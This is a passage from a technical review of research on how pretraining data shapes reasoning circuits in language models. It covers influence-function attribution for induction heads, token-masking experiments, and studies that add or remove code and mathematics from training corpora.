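Attribution within the arithmetic phase could not have revealed this advantage, because the difference between the two models came from text they had processed earlier. MAGIC's scores predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99 for both models, but they covered only text from the arithmetic phase. Deleting code traces from that phase did no more harm than deleting random blocks. Larger experiments that pretrain models with and without code can directly measure effects that attribution over a short stretch of training misses.

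### What influence on answers leaves unknown about circuits

An influence score connects a document to an output without identifying which parts of the model link them. The JavaScript function for slopes may have strengthened a circuit that picks the right numbers from the question and subtracts them in the right order. It may instead have strengthened the model's memory of the formula, or just its tendency to explain slopes in a certain way. Any of these changes would raise the probability of the same response.

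EK-FAC is also poorly suited to finding the sources of the circuits that researchers have located so far. The components that select facts and rules in Gemma, Mistral and Llama are attention heads, and Grosse and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues, and Kou and colleagues all leave attention weights out of their calculations. A document could have been decisive in forming one of these heads and still receive a low score. The specific numbers in the models' responses had little effect on the correlations between questions, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that attention might account for those numbers.

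Scores computed on the finished model may also miss the documents that built a circuit. Suppose a certain kind of text causes an attention head to form early in pretraining. Once the head works, the model predicts such text well, so the text has only a small gradient and may receive a low score. The highest scores may then go to documents that would still change the model's responses. To find the documents that built the circuit, researchers would have to measure influence on the head itself as it forms.

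## Tracing a component inside the model back to the text that formed it

Mechanistic data attribution, the method that Chen, Luo and Pan introduced, measures a training text's influence on a single attention head while the head is forming. It uses the same general formula as other influence functions, but replaces the probability of an answer with the strength of the head's function. For an induction head, this takes three choices:

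1. A metric detects the head and dates its formation. The researchers write a string of 8 to 20 random tokens twice and measure how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed it in the first. During training, this score climbs from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the 14-million-weight Pythia model, the climb takes place between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and only text from this window receives an influence score.
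2. The calculation covers only the head's own weights. These are the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, which determine where the head reads, and W_V and W_O, which determine what it copies and writes.
3. A probe measures how well the head does its job. On test strings of repeated random tokens, it adds up the head's direct contribution to the score of each token that the head should copy:

f(θ) = average over strings of Σ_t r_t · u(y_t)

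Here y_t is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, r_t is what the head adds to the residual stream at position t, and u(y_t) is the vector that converts the stream into a score for y_t. The influence of a training text z is then

I(z) = −∇_s f(θ)ᵀ H_s⁻¹ ∇_s L(z, θ)

The subscript s means that the gradients and the curvature matrix H cover only the head's weights. A positive value means that giving z more weight in training would strengthen the head.

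This calculation includes attention weights, unlike the studies that traced answers through MLP layers. It treats W_Q and W_K as one block because attention depends on their product. It also scores every sequence in the window, so sampling can't cause it to miss a rare but decisive document. However, it leaves out influence that passes through other heads. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier previous-token head, but the calculation doesn't count text's effect on that earlier head as influence on the induction head.

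### Retraining without the influential text

Chen, Luo and Pan scored between 819,200 and 1,228,800 sequences for each of four Pythia models, then retrained the models with roughly the top tenth deleted or duplicated. Deleted sequences stayed in the run but had no effect on the weights. The researchers added the duplicates at a single step, before most of the growth of the attention head being studied. Deleting sequences delayed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Previous-token heads responded in the same way when text chosen for them was deleted or duplicated.

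Random samples had no such effect, but they are a weak control because they contain less repetition than the top sequences. The researchers therefore also tried text that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the top sequences and matched them in subject area and predictability. This text had less effect, so the scores reflect more than repeated phrases. Text selected using only the head's attention pattern as the probe was also less effective.

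Text chosen for one induction head in the 14M model also strengthened the other induction heads, influencing them about ten times as much as it influenced most other heads. In the 160M model, some heads lost much of their induction score after retraining while others gained, so measuring only one head could mislead researchers about the mechanism as a whole.

### Repetition in XML, LaTeX and code

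The most influential sequences include XML files in which long encoded strings recur with small changes, a short PHP class, LaTeX source, database rows, and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. Among sequences with positive influence scores in the 14M model, the top 10% account for up to half of the total. In the larger OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, the top sequences contain repeated phrase templates, lists of months with a number after each, and fragments of web-page code. Chen, Luo and Pan did not retrain these larger models, so nobody has confirmed that the sequences have an effect there.

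In all of these texts, an earlier passage predicts a later one. This suggests a simpler cause for the reasoning circuits than code and mathematics, since an encoded string in an XML file performs no computation and "Aczg" has no meaning.

To test this with artificial text, the researchers gave 2,000 top sequences from the 14M model to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which described about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new examples. Adding 10,000 to 100,000 generated sequences raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10–16% in all four models, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest. In the 160M model, templates from the 14M model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while its own templates raised it only to 0.521. The generated text worked better than the natural text in small amounts but worse at 100,000 sequences, probably because the templates offered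 too little variety.

### Forming sooner, or forming at all

The heads ended at about the same strength whether Chen, Luo and Pan deleted or duplicated the influential text. Influential sequences were spread evenly through the window, and those from before, during and after the sharp rise in the score worked equally well as replacements. The researchers conclude that the heads form once a model has processed enough text of the right kind, and that influential sequences make this happen sooner. The LaTeX and XML files in the top tenth therefore affected when the heads formed but weren't necessary for them to form.

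Text outside the top tenth also contains plenty of repetition, such as a name mentioned twice in ordinary prose. In two other experiments, the whole corpus gave the model no incentive to copy, and the heads mostly failed to form.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, work in the opposite direction from attribution. They choose a change in the network's components, Δμ, and calculate the change in the data that should produce it:

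Δh = χ⁺ Δμ

The matrix χ records how each component responds when a token counts slightly more in training, and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse. For the induction heads of a two-layer network with 3 million weights, the calculation using χ⁺ identifies tokens that complete a repeated pattern. When these tokens counted for nothing in training, induction heads barely formed. The heads formed sooner and more strongly when the tokens counted two or four times as much as usual. Networks usually had one induction head under normal training and often had three when the tokens counted four times as much.

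Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, training a model with 1 billion weights on 41.7 billion tokens of text. Their training procedure, Hapax, leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context. This excludes 31.7% of tokens. The model still receives these tokens as input, but it isn't trained to predict them.

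| Experiment | What no longer changed the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Luo and Pan, 14M to 160M | About a tenth of sequences, chosen by influence | Heads formed later, with similar final strength |
| Chen, Luo and Pan, 14M | A random 95% of sequences | Induction score still rose |
| Wang and Murfet, 3M | Tokens that complete a repeated pattern | Almost no induction heads |
| Şahin and colleagues, 1B | Tokens that complete a repeated pair | 1 strongly matching head instead of 12, out of 128 |
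| Şahin and colleagues, 1B | The same number of random tokens | Copying accuracy of 93.5%, against 93.7% with ordinary training |

The last row covers only the first 5,000 steps, when the Hapax model copied random tokens with 13.3% accuracy. The comparison shows that it matters which tokens training leaves out, but their number makes little difference.

Together, the experiments suggest that induction heads need repetition that a model can exploit, but not any particular genre of text. A corpus without LaTeX would still produce them, though perhaps later. The one strong head in the Hapax model may have arisen without any reward for copying. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing previous-token heads into a network with random weights, some heads in later layers immediately attended, though only weakly, to the right positions. Part of a component's behaviour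 can therefore come from chance and from components that formed for other reasons.

### What the heads contribute to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt. Chen, Luo and Pan measured it by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50. This difference shrank when they delayed the formation of induction heads and grew when they sped it up. They regard this as causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning.

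Şahin and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion. A similar measure rose suddenly in their ordinary model and worsened in the Hapax model. But when they counted only positions where copying could not give the right token, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models hardly differed. The usual measure therefore mostly detects copying, so we should expect strengthening copying heads to improve it.

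Şahin and colleagues also tested 34 tasks in which the model has to supply the answer itself, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. When the researchers excluded cases where the right answer happened to appear among the examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%. Both models acquired this ability at about the same point in training. These tasks test recall and pattern recognition, not deduction, and the main results come from one training run per method. Still, the results show that an ability can develop at the same time as induction heads without depending on them.

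### A theory of competing circuits

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why some text forms these circuits faster. They study transformers without MLP layers on tasks in which the next token depends on a few short blocks of earlier tokens. Under their assumptions, training changes the weights only along a small number of directions, each with a simple meaning. A network with two layers and one head per layer has 28 such directions, of which four matter most. Three of them make up the induction head: attending to the previous token, matching the current token to an earlier one, and writing out the token found there. The fourth is a memorised association, such as "Turing" after "Alan".

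The memorised association forms first, because it takes only one direction. Once it predicts a token correctly, that token no longer provides any gradient for the induction head. Let f_r be the share of predictions that follow a token too rare to have a memorised partner, and let f_v be how often a common token comes before something other than its usual partner. The association then multiplies the induction head's gradient by approximately

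f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

If both are 0.1, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head receives 19% of the gradient it would otherwise get. Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long context makes the gradient about b times as large.

This would explain why XML files with encoded strings are so influential. Such a string has no usual continuation to memorise, and parts of it recur many times in one document. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a corpus with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have occurred before in the same context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. If four of ten tokens are repeats and two of these are followed by the same token as before, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5.

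Starting weights also affect which circuit forms. In a network with three layers and one head in each, the heads in any two layers can form an induction head. Musat and colleagues found that small differences in the starting weights could change which pair formed it, and that a large starting weight outside a circuit could help that circuit form by hindering a competing one. The data can therefore make an induction head likely without determining which heads will form it.

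The proofs assume idealised conditions: the vectors for different tokens are exactly perpendicular, the matrices that determine what a head copies never change, and each update averages over all possible data. They show only that a network that starts on the special directions stays on them. Musat and colleagues observed ordinary networks moving towards these directions in training but have not proved that this always happens.

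### Following circuits from checkpoint to checkpoint

Developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used checkpoints to follow circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights as they trained on 300 billion tokens. In one of the four tasks, the models had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

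Models of different sizes acquired the same components after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion. Individual heads later changed function. One head in the 160M model began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over, so the model performed as well as before. The steps of the computation stayed much the same. Tigges and colleagues warn that this stability may not hold for harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

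All Pythia sizes train on the same data, so the agreement between them can't show how that data affects the timing. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia-1B with two models that have about as many active weights but were trained on a different corpus. In all three, induction heads formed within the first 0.3–2% of training. For one of them, the earliest public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed well before Xu could detect them. The models also differ in architecture, so it is hard to attribute any difference in timing to the text.

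The early circuits contained about two thirds of the final induction heads, but also many heads that later lost the role, so only about a third of all the heads involved were common to both stages. Some of the former induction heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, and the copying behaviour still depended on them. A head traced in a finished model may therefore be a late replacement, whose training history is of little use for explaining how the circuit first arose.

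Chance may have less effect on when attention heads take on a function than on which heads do. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in Pythia-14M models with different random seeds.

### From copying to deduction

Text that teaches a model to copy may do little to teach it to combine statements. The two skills overlap when a model reasons by chaining copies, as Maltoni and Ferrara's small network did. Musat and colleagues studied tasks including two-hop induction, in which a network finds B after A and then C after B. They recovered the circuits that trained networks use for this task, but their two results on the effect of data cover only a single hop.

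If competition works the same way over several hops, text whose conclusions a model can recall would do little to form a reasoning circuit. A model that already associates Socrates with being mortal can complete the syllogism without using the premises, so the text provides little gradient for learning the inference. Premises about invented or changing facts would provide more.

An experiment on brackets comes closer to testing whether a model learns an inference or a shortcut. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy on this data either by checking the nesting or by just counting. The omitted sequences show which method it uses, because only a network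 that counts would accept them.

On the original data, 100 networks averaged 31% on these test sequences. Wang and Murfet then estimated which training examples would favour one method over the other and added more of them. With extra sequences that were correctly nested except for surplus closing brackets at the end, all 100 networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. With extra sequences that had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but more closed than opened for much of their length, the average rose to 49.7%. This second change worked by making nesting easier to learn, not by making counting harder as they had predicted.

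Both methods produce the same answer for every added sequence, so none of the new examples directly shows that counting is wrong. Similarly, text that favours a reasoning circuit over a shortcut might contain no case where the two would produce different answers. A search for documents that demonstrate valid inference could miss this text, but it might be found by computing influence scores for the component.

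### A probe for a head that selects the applicable rule

Applying mechanistic data attribution to deduction would take a test that copying cannot pass. The rule-locating heads in *A Implies B* would be a risky starting point. From the C in the question, they attend to the C at the end of the right rule, and a duplicate-token head could do that without recognising a rule. A better prompt would be:

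"Rule 1: if K and L, then M. Rule 2: if L and P, then N. K is false. L is true. P is true. The rule that applies is Rule"

The right continuation is 2. A twin prompt makes K true and P false, which changes the answer to 1. Every letter stays in place, and "true" and "false" occur equally often in both, so a model can't tell the twins apart by counting or matching words. It has to connect the truth values with the conditions. The three choices could then look like this:

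- The metric is the share of attention that the head places on the applicable rule minus the share on the other rule, averaged over both twins. A head with 70% on the applicable rule and 10% on the other scores 0.6. One that always prefers Rule 2 by the same margin scores 0.
- The parameters are all four matrices of the head if it helps to write the rule number. For a head that only locates the rule, W_Q and W_K would be enough.
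- The probe compares what the head writes at the end of the two prompts. With r for its output on the first prompt, r′ for its output on the twin, and u₁ and u₂ for the vectors that give the scores of the tokens "1" and "2", it is

f(θ) = average over pairs of ½ (r − r′) · (u₂ − u₁)

If the head raises "2" over "1" by 3 points in the first prompt and by −1 in the twin, f is 2. If it raises "2" by 3 points in both, f is 0, because its effect doesn't depend on the truth values. A head that only locates the rule may not affect the output directly, so its probe would be the logarithm of its attention to the correct rule.

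Nguyen and colleagues found that heads that match a rule's conditions are concentrated in the middle layers, after the heads that read the facts. The rule-selecting head depends on those earlier heads, but its influence scores would not count the text that formed the earlier heads, so researchers would need to score each group separately. They should also score an induction head in the same model, because documents that rank high for both may only train the model to copy.

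The retraining test would need stricter controls than random text, such as documents that match the top documents in subject, repetition and number of words like "if" and "therefore". If deleting the top documents weakens the head and lowers accuracy on the twins more than deleting the controls does, the top documents affected both the head and the accuracy. Disabling the head in each retrained model would then show whether it accounts for the difference in accuracy. Some prompts should also contain no applicable rule, since the output of a head that always selects one does not depend on whether the rule's conditions are met.

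### Obstacles to running the test

The first difficulty is finding when such a head forms. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed a simpler skill through checkpoints of OLMo-2. The 1B model could copy a repeated label by the first checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. It didn't learn to withhold a label when none had repeated until between 315 and 839 billion tokens, and it learned to retrieve a label by its class even later. By 42 billion tokens, the 7B model mostly withheld a label when none had repeated, while Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on the task throughout training. Selecting a rule is probably at least as hard, so the small Pythia models that take little compute to retrain may never develop a head for it.

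The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes multi-step reasoning as appearing suddenly, after a period of memorisation. If so, researchers would have to score only the text from a short window of training. But much of this evidence comes from small transformers trained on invented facts. If the window in a large model were as wide as the gap between those two OLMo-2 checkpoints, it would hold 524 billion tokens, about 250 times as many as the window for the 14M model.

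Influence scores also depend on when in training they are measured. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that a training sample's influence can peak sharply when a model enters a new stage of learning, and can change from helpful to harmful. Scores from a checkpoint that is too late could therefore point to the wrong documents. Some attention heads may not come from pretraining. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) identifies heads that join mathematical reasoning circuits only after post-training. The influential text for those heads might be worked solutions or the model's own rewarded answers.

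Tracing takes less compute than retraining. Chen, Luo and Pan used about 12 GPU-hours to trace a head in Pythia-14M and 384 in OLMo-2-7B, but considered retraining the OLMo-2 models too compute-intensive. Researchers could reduce the compute for retraining by starting from a checkpoint just before the head forms. They would still need several runs for each treatment, because chance can change which head takes on which role.

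Even a successful run might show only that the chosen documents change how fast the head forms, as happened with induction heads. To find out whether a rule-selecting head needs a certain kind of text, researchers would have to remove the incentive to select rules from the entire corpus, as Hapax does for copying. A simple program can find every repeated pair of tokens, but not every token whose prediction depends on choosing a rule. A strong language model could label those tokens, but it would have to read the whole corpus, and any tokens it missed would still train the head.

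## Adding and removing code and mathematics in pretraining

Code and mathematics are much easier to remove from a corpus than every token whose prediction depends on choosing a rule, because most code comes from software repositories and much mathematics from a few known collections. Several groups have pretrained models with different amounts of code or mathematics and compared their test scores. Only one group also examined the models' internals, so the other groups' results concern only the first of the three causal links, whether changing the data changes the model's behaviour.

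### How code got its reputation

OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved at chain-of-thought reasoning from one series to the next. As Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) recount in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Fu and Khot speculated in 2022 that code in the training data was at least partly responsible. This is plausible because later lines of a program depend on values and conditions set earlier, so predicting code could train a model to keep track of them, which deduction also requires. The survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025) still presents code's benefit to reasoning as established. But comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of code, since they usually differ in many other ways.

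Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model with 2.6 billion weights on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and about 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with PanGu, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 100 gigabytes of similar text.

| Test | Text only | Text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 36.4% | 40.9% |
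| Legal examination | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| School science | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 36.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (OCNLI) | 41.7% | 40.5% |
| The same question on another dataset (CMNLI) | 45.1% | 43.5% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that code in pretraining improves reasoning in general, but on the logic test the model with code probably answered only one more question correctly. Every logic score in the paper is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions. The published version, by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), gives a p-value of about 0.000004 for this comparison, but the significance test used the models' predicted scores. One more correct answer out of 22 could not be that significant. The model with code did slightly worse on the two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, which are closer to deduction than the science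 questions.

The comparison is also confounded by the amount of training data. Petty and colleagues put it at about 42 billion tokens for the model with code and 26.5 billion for PanGu, so the additional training might explain the gains. The models also have different numbers of attention heads and divide text into tokens differently. Ma and colleagues tried only one share of code in pretraining, a third of the data by size, and varied the mixture only in instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example requests and responses.

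In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data. Average performance on 11 language tests that they classify as reasoning was highest at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher in relative terms than without code. It stayed about as high up to 75% code and then fell steeply. Compared with the model trained without code, scores on world knowledge were 3.4% lower at 25% code and 31% lower at 75%.

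The order of training made a bigger difference. A model that trained on code first and then mostly on text did 8.8% better on the reasoning tests than one that trained on text throughout. A model trained on an even mixture of code and text throughout did only 3.2% better. Lee and colleagues also found an advantage to training on code before arithmetic in much smaller models. However, the 11 reasoning tests include question answering, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to, and a model could improve on these without getting better at deduction.

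### Separating programs from explanations of programs

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, question whether earlier studies measured the effect of code. They divided a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven domains: web pages, code, code mixed with natural language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. Their code domain contains only standalone programs and functions without comments or instructions, mostly from GitHub. The mixed domain includes notebooks, question-and-answer pages, tutorials and web formats such as HTML.

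The researchers pretrained one model on the full mixture, one without the code domain and one without the mathematics domain. They kept the mixed domain when they removed code. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, with the removed data replaced by more data from the other domains in proportion to their size. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks, called experts.

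The models processed only a small fraction of the corpus. The paper's appendix describes 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, a common length, that would be about 200 billion tokens, or 2% of the corpus. The results therefore show the effect of code in a fairly short training run, and any dependence on code or mathematics could look different after several trillion tokens.

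The model with code was much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. Code made almost no difference on GSM8K, a set of school word problems (+0.4%), but on harder tests the model with code scored 22.64% lower (MATH), 47.16% lower (OlympiadBench) and 71.53% lower (Minerva-Math).

These percentages must be relative. A fall of 71.53 percentage points would require a starting score above 71%, but the paper's smaller models score between 7% and 18% on Minerva-Math when mathematics is in their training data. If the model without code had scored 14%, a relative loss of 71.53% would leave about 4%, ten points lower. Including mathematics raised the score on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, by 37.11%, but the smaller models score only between 1% and 6% on it, so the gain may be only a point or two.

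Mathematics had mixed effects on programming. It raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a test with competition problems, by 11.26%. But it lowered the score by 17.30% on CruxEval, which asks what a short program will output or which input would produce a given output, and by 6.12% on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. Zhao, Fang and colleagues suggest that mathematics teaches the symbolic problem-solving that competitions require but interferes with the mixed kind of reasoning needed to follow a program.

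### Results in four smaller models

The researchers repeated the experiment with two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which have 32 and 16 experts instead of 64, and with two dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They report the same overall pattern, and average mathematics scores were lower with code in all four models. But results on individual tests often didn't match those of the main experiment.

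| Model | MATH-500, with and without code | OlympiadBench, with and without code | CruxEval, with and without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4%, 33.6% | 10.2%, 9.3% | 24.8%, 21.1% |
| 16 experts | 24.0%, 27.0% | 14.2%, 10.8% | 19.1%, 14.3% |
| Dense, 5 billion weights | 38.0%, 45.4% | 15.6%, 12.9% | 35.9%, 34.9% |
| Dense, 1 billion weights | 22.8%, 25.6% | 4.2%, 0.6% | 13.4%, 11.9% |

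Code lowered the score on MATH-500 every time, but it raised the score on OlympiadBench in all four models. Mathematics raised the score on CruxEval in all four. The main experiment, by contrast, has a loss of 47% on OlympiadBench and 17% on CruxEval. On CodeForces, mathematics helped one model, made no difference to two and hurt one.

The results for the smaller models contain errors too. For example, several averages are identical for the models with 16 and 32 experts, and some scores seem to be in the wrong columns. So the disagreement doesn't refute the main experiment, but it does mean the claim that code does the most harm to the hardest mathematics rests mainly on one set of models.

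Removing mathematics had a much clearer effect. The model with 32 experts fell from 26.4% to 7.0% on MATH-500 and from 54.6% to 25.3% on GSM8K. Training on the remaining domains didn't make up for the missing mathematical text, at least in a run of this length.

### What counts as code

Zhao, Fang and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier studies to different definitions of code. Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup such as HTML and Markdown as code, and these files often contain ordinary prose, including explanations. On this account, the earlier gains came from text that combines explanation with symbols, and standalone programs contributed little.

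Some of Aryabumi and colleagues' own results fit this account. When they replaced 15% of a code-only model's data with GitHub issues, programming questions and notebooks, its score on the reasoning tests rose by 6.3%. Replacing 20% with markup raised it by 2.8%. But the rest of these models' training data was code, so almost any prose might have helped them with language tests. The largest gain, 9%, came from replacing 10% with Python problems whose solutions had passed formal verification, which suggests that the quality of code matters as well as the amount of prose around it.

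The account fits Ma and colleagues' study less well, because they added Python files rather than markup. Python files usually contain comments, but the roughly 15 billion extra training tokens are a simpler explanation for a gain.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues also kept the mixed domain in every model's training data, so they did not test whether it causes the gains. A test would remove the mixed domain and keep standalone code. Tutorials in the mixed domain could also have taught some of the same skills as the removed programs, such as tracking the value of a variable. Aryabumi and colleagues removed GitHub and StackExchange from their text corpus, so their model without code had little similar material from which to learn these skills. Standalone code could therefore be useful in their experiment but redundant in the later one.

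The effect of code also differs between tests. Including standalone code lowered scores by 2.11% on PIQA and 2.39% on HellaSwag, which both test everyday knowledge of physical situations. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found a similar tendency in models with 1 billion weights as code rose from 25% to 45% of the data. The correlation between code and accuracy was −0.94 for HellaSwag and −0.77 for PIQA, but +0.51 for SocialIQA, which tests knowledge of social situations. These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only three shares of code, and they don't show how much accuracy changed. They do suggest that an average over tests labelled as reasoning can rise or fall with code, depending on which tests it includes.

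### Mathematical texts that look like code

If programs themselves do not teach reasoning, other text might provide the same kind of structure without the drawbacks of code. Zhao, Fang and colleagues looked for such text in their mathematics domain. They trained a small classifier on 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, then applied it to the mathematical documents. They kept the documents it scored as most like code and called them cognitive scaffolds.

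One of their illustrations is the problem of finding all integers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution consists of labelled steps:

1. Let d = n² + n + 1. Since n³ − 1 = (n − 1)d, dividing n³ by d leaves the same remainder as dividing 1 by d.
2. Because n⁵ = n³ · n², the expression n⁵ + n² + 1 leaves the same remainder as 2n² + 1.
3. Subtracting 2d from 2n² + 1 leaves −2n − 1, so d must divide 2n + 1.
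4. For most n, d is larger than 2n + 1 in absolute value and can't divide it. That leaves only −2, −1, 0 and 1, and all four work.

In code and mathematics, each step uses the result of an earlier one, as in a written deduction. Training on such text favors inferring what follows from the earlier lines, although a model could also learn only the style.

The researchers replaced part of the mathematics domain with these samples and kept its share of the training tokens the same. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, and programming scores fell by about 1%. The samples helped most on the tests where standalone code did the most damage.

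| Test | Effect of including standalone code | Effect of including structured samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% | −6.29% |
| CMath (Chinese school problems) | −3% | −2.00% |
| MathBench | −10.23% | +14.51% |
| College Math | −12.48% | +30.05% |
| MATH | −22.64% | +23.17% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% | +47.78% |

The researchers attribute the losses on GSM8K and CMath to interference, because many of these problems need only a short answer in plain language.

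They attribute the gains to the structure of the reasoning, but the selection changed the length and layout of the texts far more than the number of derivation steps. The selected texts have an average length of 2,821, compared with 531 for the original mathematics, so the same number of tokens holds fewer texts. The measure of indentation is 0.5446 for the selected texts and 0.0006 for the original ones. The average number of derivation steps rises only from 3.4 to 4.4.

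The classifier's training explains the difference in layout. The researchers removed passages with indentation, brackets and programming keywords from the ordinary web text, so the classifier could recognise code by these features alone. It identified code with a precision of 99.98%, but this doesn't show that it recognises structured reasoning in mathematics. The mathematics domain also contains artificial texts that the researchers generated. If these are indented more often than web texts, the classifier may have picked many of them, and the gain might come from their content or quality.

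Two more training runs would help distinguish these explanations. One would use the selected samples with their indentation removed, and the other would use unselected mathematical texts of the same length and origin. If the selected samples still did better in both comparisons, the order and content of their steps would be a more likely cause.

### Expert routing as evidence about mechanism

Zhao, Fang and colleagues also looked at the inside of their models. For each token, the router gives every expert a weight and passes the token to those with the highest weights. If x is the vector that arrives from the attention heads, the layer computes

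E_s(x) + Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

where E_i is the i-th chosen expert, g_i is its weight, and E_s is a shared expert that processes every token. The researchers recorded how often models with different training data used each expert while answering questions on mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

They compared two models' routing with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the shares of routing that go to each expert in the two models, and let M be the average of P and Q. The divergence is

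½ Σ_i P_i log₂(P_i/M_i) + ½ Σ_i Q_i log₂(Q_i/M_i)

It is 0 if the two models use every expert equally often and 1 if they have no expert in common.

Removing code changed the routing considerably on programming questions and somewhat on mathematics questions. Removing mathematics changed the routing on mathematics questions. Removing the structured samples caused smaller changes, spread over many experts. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the structured samples improve reasoning without reassigning the experts.

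The evidence is weak because the numbering of experts is arbitrary. Suppose one model sends 80% of its tokens to expert 1 and 20% to expert 2, while another does the reverse. If the two experts' roles are also swapped, the models work identically, yet the divergence is 0.28. Experts with the same number may keep matching roles for a while if the models start from the same random weights, but different training data can still lead them to take on different roles. The researchers also recorded routing while the models generated text. A model trained without code probably answers programming questions differently, and different text would change the routing even if the router were the same.

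Small changes in routing are hard to interpret too. They could mean that structured samples strengthen reasoning throughout the network, but they would also occur if the samples mainly taught the model a layout. None of the measurements shows that an expert combines premises, and the researchers did not disable any expert to see whether the gain on hard mathematics would disappear. Experts also belong to the MLP part of a layer, while studies of deduction have so far identified mostly attention heads. The routing analysis therefore shows that training data affect which experts process the tokens, but it does not identify a reasoning circuit that the data formed.

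### Which properties of code matter

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, altered code in controlled ways to find out what makes it useful. They collected 120,000 programming tasks and had GPT-4o-mini write the solutions in ten programming languages. They then made altered versions of this dataset and ran 3,331 experiments, fine-tuning 14 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on the different versions.

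Some of the changes affect meaning. For example, the researchers renamed every variable to a placeholder such as var_1, replaced keywords such as "if" with nonsense words, or replaced the comments with misleading ones. Other changes affect structure. For example, they removed all spaces and line breaks, or rewrote the program as pseudocode, a flowchart, an invented programming language or a numbered list of steps in English.

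Nearly all the changes lowered scores, and changes to structure lowered them more than changes to meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. Yet pseudocode and flowcharts, which count as structural changes, often worked as well as real code on tasks that did not require writing a program. The average for structural changes therefore combines harmful changes with nearly harmless ones. The lists of steps in English generally did worst, while code with misleading comments remained competitive with the original.

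These results suggest that a model benefits more from a visible layout of steps and branches than from meaningful names or programs that run. Zhao, Fang and colleagues' classifier also selected for layout, and the texts it picked improved scores on hard mathematics. But numbered steps in English also have an explicit order, and they helped little, so explanation in words can't be the only useful ingredient in mixtures of code and text. Symbols may matter because they show exactly which earlier result a step uses, whereas English often relies on words such as "it" or "the result".

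Waheed and colleagues also compared programming languages. Models fine-tuned on Python often did best on language tasks, and those fine-tuned on Java or Rust were often among the best at mathematics, but the differences were small. The researchers suggest that Python is closer to English and that languages like Rust make more details of a computation explicit.

All of these results come from fine-tuning pretrained models, most of which had presumably already seen plenty of code. Code-like examples may therefore elicit a way of working that the models had already learned. Code without spaces could fail to elicit it, or could teach the models to format their answers badly, and still help a model trained from scratch. To show which properties of code produce an ability, researchers would have to make the same changes to pretraining data.

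### Leaving out one dataset at a time

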